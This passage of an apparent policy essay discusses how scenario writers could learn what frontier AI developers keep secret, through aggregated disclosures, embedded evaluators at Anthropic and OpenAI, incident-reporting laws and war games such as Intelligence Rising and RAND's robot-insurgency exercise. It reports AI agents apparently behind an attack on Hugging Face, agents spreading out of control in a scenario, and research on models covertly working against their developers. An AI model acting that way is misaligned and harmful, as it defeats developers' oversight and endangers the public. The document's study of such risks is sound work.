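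The mean isn't very useful to scenario writers anyway. Four developers at 30% each would have the same mean as the four above, but a single company at 60% could pull away from the rest. The intermediary could publish bands instead: two developers below 25%, one between 25 and 50%, and one above 50%. Bands would show the spread, but the leader would also learn from them that it is leading. Developers most want to keep this kind of information about the race secret, and it is also what scenario writers most want to know.

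Publishing the figures late would normally make them less sensitive, but AI changes so fast that after a long delay they would be out of date. If Anthropic had published its index six months late, readers in August would have seen a figure of under 1% when the current figure was 26%.

The intermediary also has to be able to trust the developers' reports. Developers, like any adviser with a stake in the outcome, have reasons to slant them, so someone needs to check the figures against internal records and make all the companies use the same definition.

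### What competition law allows

Rivals who exchange sensitive information can break competition law even if they never agree on prices. American agencies used to offer a safe harbour for surveys in health care, and companies in other industries relied on it too. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five companies had to contribute, and none could account for more than a quarter of any statistic. It also had to be impossible to identify any company's data from the results.

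The four developers would fail the safe harbour's requirement for five contributors, and the largest figure makes up half of their total. They couldn't rely on the safe harbour anyway, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew it in 2023. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A survey can still be legal, but lawyers have less official guidance to cite when they advise a nervous company.

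The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat genuinely aggregated data as much less risky, provided that individual companies' figures are hard to recognise. With only four or five frontier developers, those figures can usually be recognised. Past incident counts are probably safer to share than the date of a future release, which rivals can use to work out when they need to launch. Convenors can reduce the risk by collecting figures separately, publishing only what an outside lawyer has cleared, and keeping prices and release dates out of joint sessions.

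### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can learn more by working inside a company or by receiving information from it in confidence. For example, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on this non-public evidence, and scenario writers could do the same.

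In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development.

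Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

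Infobae reports that employees may not share customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture with METR, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists these categories as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because METR can take account of material it can't publish, but only if it has seen it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations, including Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, another research group, does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

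| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; no veto on publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
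| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publishes findings |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI says METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these points come from the companies' own announcements. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can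 read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fairly concludes that the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that the arrangement doesn't provide the employee-level access Altman pledged. Under a rule he quotes, which matters a great deal for scenarios, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers will then at least know where the gaps are, which they usually don't.

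Even outside researchers who get access may not fully understand what they find. Mother Jones reports that those who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident.

Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is there because Anthropic invited it, bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them.

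Embedded evaluators should give scenario writers better evidence on whether developers can control their systems, but they will help less with other variables. OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment and safeguards, not release plans or its products' effect on jobs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise concentrates on models that secretly subvert their developers.

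A convenor could still ask an embedded evaluator to read a draft set of scenarios and strike out any that events inside the company have already overtaken. This would use private knowledge without publishing it, though some would still leak. For example, if the scenarios have AI doing 10, 30 or 60% of research today and the evaluator strikes out the 10% scenario, everyone learns that the company has probably passed 10%. The company would have to agree in advance to leaks of that size.

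### What developers have to report by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

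The law leaves two large gaps for scenario writers. First, some relevant incidents may not have to be reported. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes injury or death, and deception by a model counts if it gets around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a website and hurts nobody might not qualify. Second, the reports are confidential. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year, but there are so few developers that each can subtract its own incidents from the total and learn how many the others had.

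The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This also informs officials before the public, and those who have read the reports can't freely discuss them in a workshop. New York's RAISE Act will add more duties in January 2027. All these laws should help governments more than they help open scenario exercises, at least at first. They also cover incidents much more thoroughly than the pace of research.

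Lawsuits can reveal information that companies would not volunteer, such as the 80 alleged incidents. But a company in court will tell its staff to say less in public, so a convenor may find it harder to recruit engineers at the same time as the documents become available.

### Playing the absent developers

If developers stay away or can't speak freely, other people can play their roles. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews ways of studying AI's future, from novels to expert surveys. It finds participatory methods such as workshops and role-play perhaps the most promising, as long as they are realistic, integrative and driven by data. Secrecy among developers makes it hard to base these exercises on data.

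Avin's survey led to Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research capacity among projects and chooses two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep either action secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

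Facilitators repeatedly saw companies warn governments about safety but neglect it themselves until late in the game. They also saw teams steal each other's research. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, somebody often cheated. In almost every game, facilitators asked the winning team whether it wanted to delay deployment, and no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

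That last result is the most striking, because many of the players came from backgrounds in which people know about AI safety concerns. If people who know about a danger still take the risk when playing a company in a race, their situation probably explains much of their behavior. However, people may take more risks in a game because the harm isn't real.

The game's own rules may have produced some of the other findings:

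| Facilitators' finding | Feature of the game that favours it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | By design, companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first |
| Deception is common | Teams can act in secret |
| China is more consistent than the United States | Only the American team faces elections, every two turns |

The finding about China is also weak because none of the 43 games took place there and players were mostly American or European. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States. Facilitators noticed that many players felt more comfortable playing Western actors. The games therefore show how well-informed Westerners imagine the Chinese government acting, and a Chinese official might play the part differently.

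Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections and co-wrote the paper. They completed a record form for only 17 of the games. Gruetzemacher's team also concedes that the game concentrated on big companies and missed the importance of start-ups and open models. Four of the games were for AI companies, so some real developers played. Comparing those four with the rest would be an easy way to see whether developers act differently from people playing their roles.

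RAND's "Day After" exercises put players in government instead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same crisis. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and players acting as the president's senior security advisers must recommend a response without knowing who did it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and have spread around the world.

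Of the fifty participants, seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research bodies. Nobody was listed from an AI developer. Participants found that their response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter further aggression, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to contain it. They thought it would be very hard to do both at once.

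Players also wanted a way to analyse an unknown AI model quickly, and noticed that most people with the skills to do this work for private companies. This result is useful because it replaces a general complaint about secrecy with a list of what a government would need from developers within hours.

The Hugging Face attack later resembled the first half of this story, without the deaths. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, about as long as RAND's players waited for an answer. But RAND's players got their answer from the facilitator, whereas in July it came from OpenAI itself. RAND could add a developer to the game that learns the truth first and has to decide when to tell the US government.

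### Finding out which secrets matter

Role-play can show what a company would be tempted to do if it were six months ahead of its rivals. For example, the company might hide its lead, and its government might prefer not to ask about it. But players can use only the facts they are given, so they can't learn whether any company actually has such a lead by playing more games.

Convenors can run the same game several times, changing only the hidden fact. In one version, the leading developer's AI systems do 10% of its research, in another 30%, and in a third 60%. If the players in government choose the same measures at 10% and 30% but very different ones at 60%, the convenor needs to know only whether any developer has passed some level between 30% and 60%, not every developer's figure.

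An intermediary would leak much less by publishing whether any developer is above 50% than by publishing the mean. For the four developers, it would publish only "yes". The developer at 60% learns nothing about its rivals, and the other three learn that somebody is ahead but not who or by how much. They might still speed up in response, but a government that has to choose between two policies may well find the answer worth that risk.
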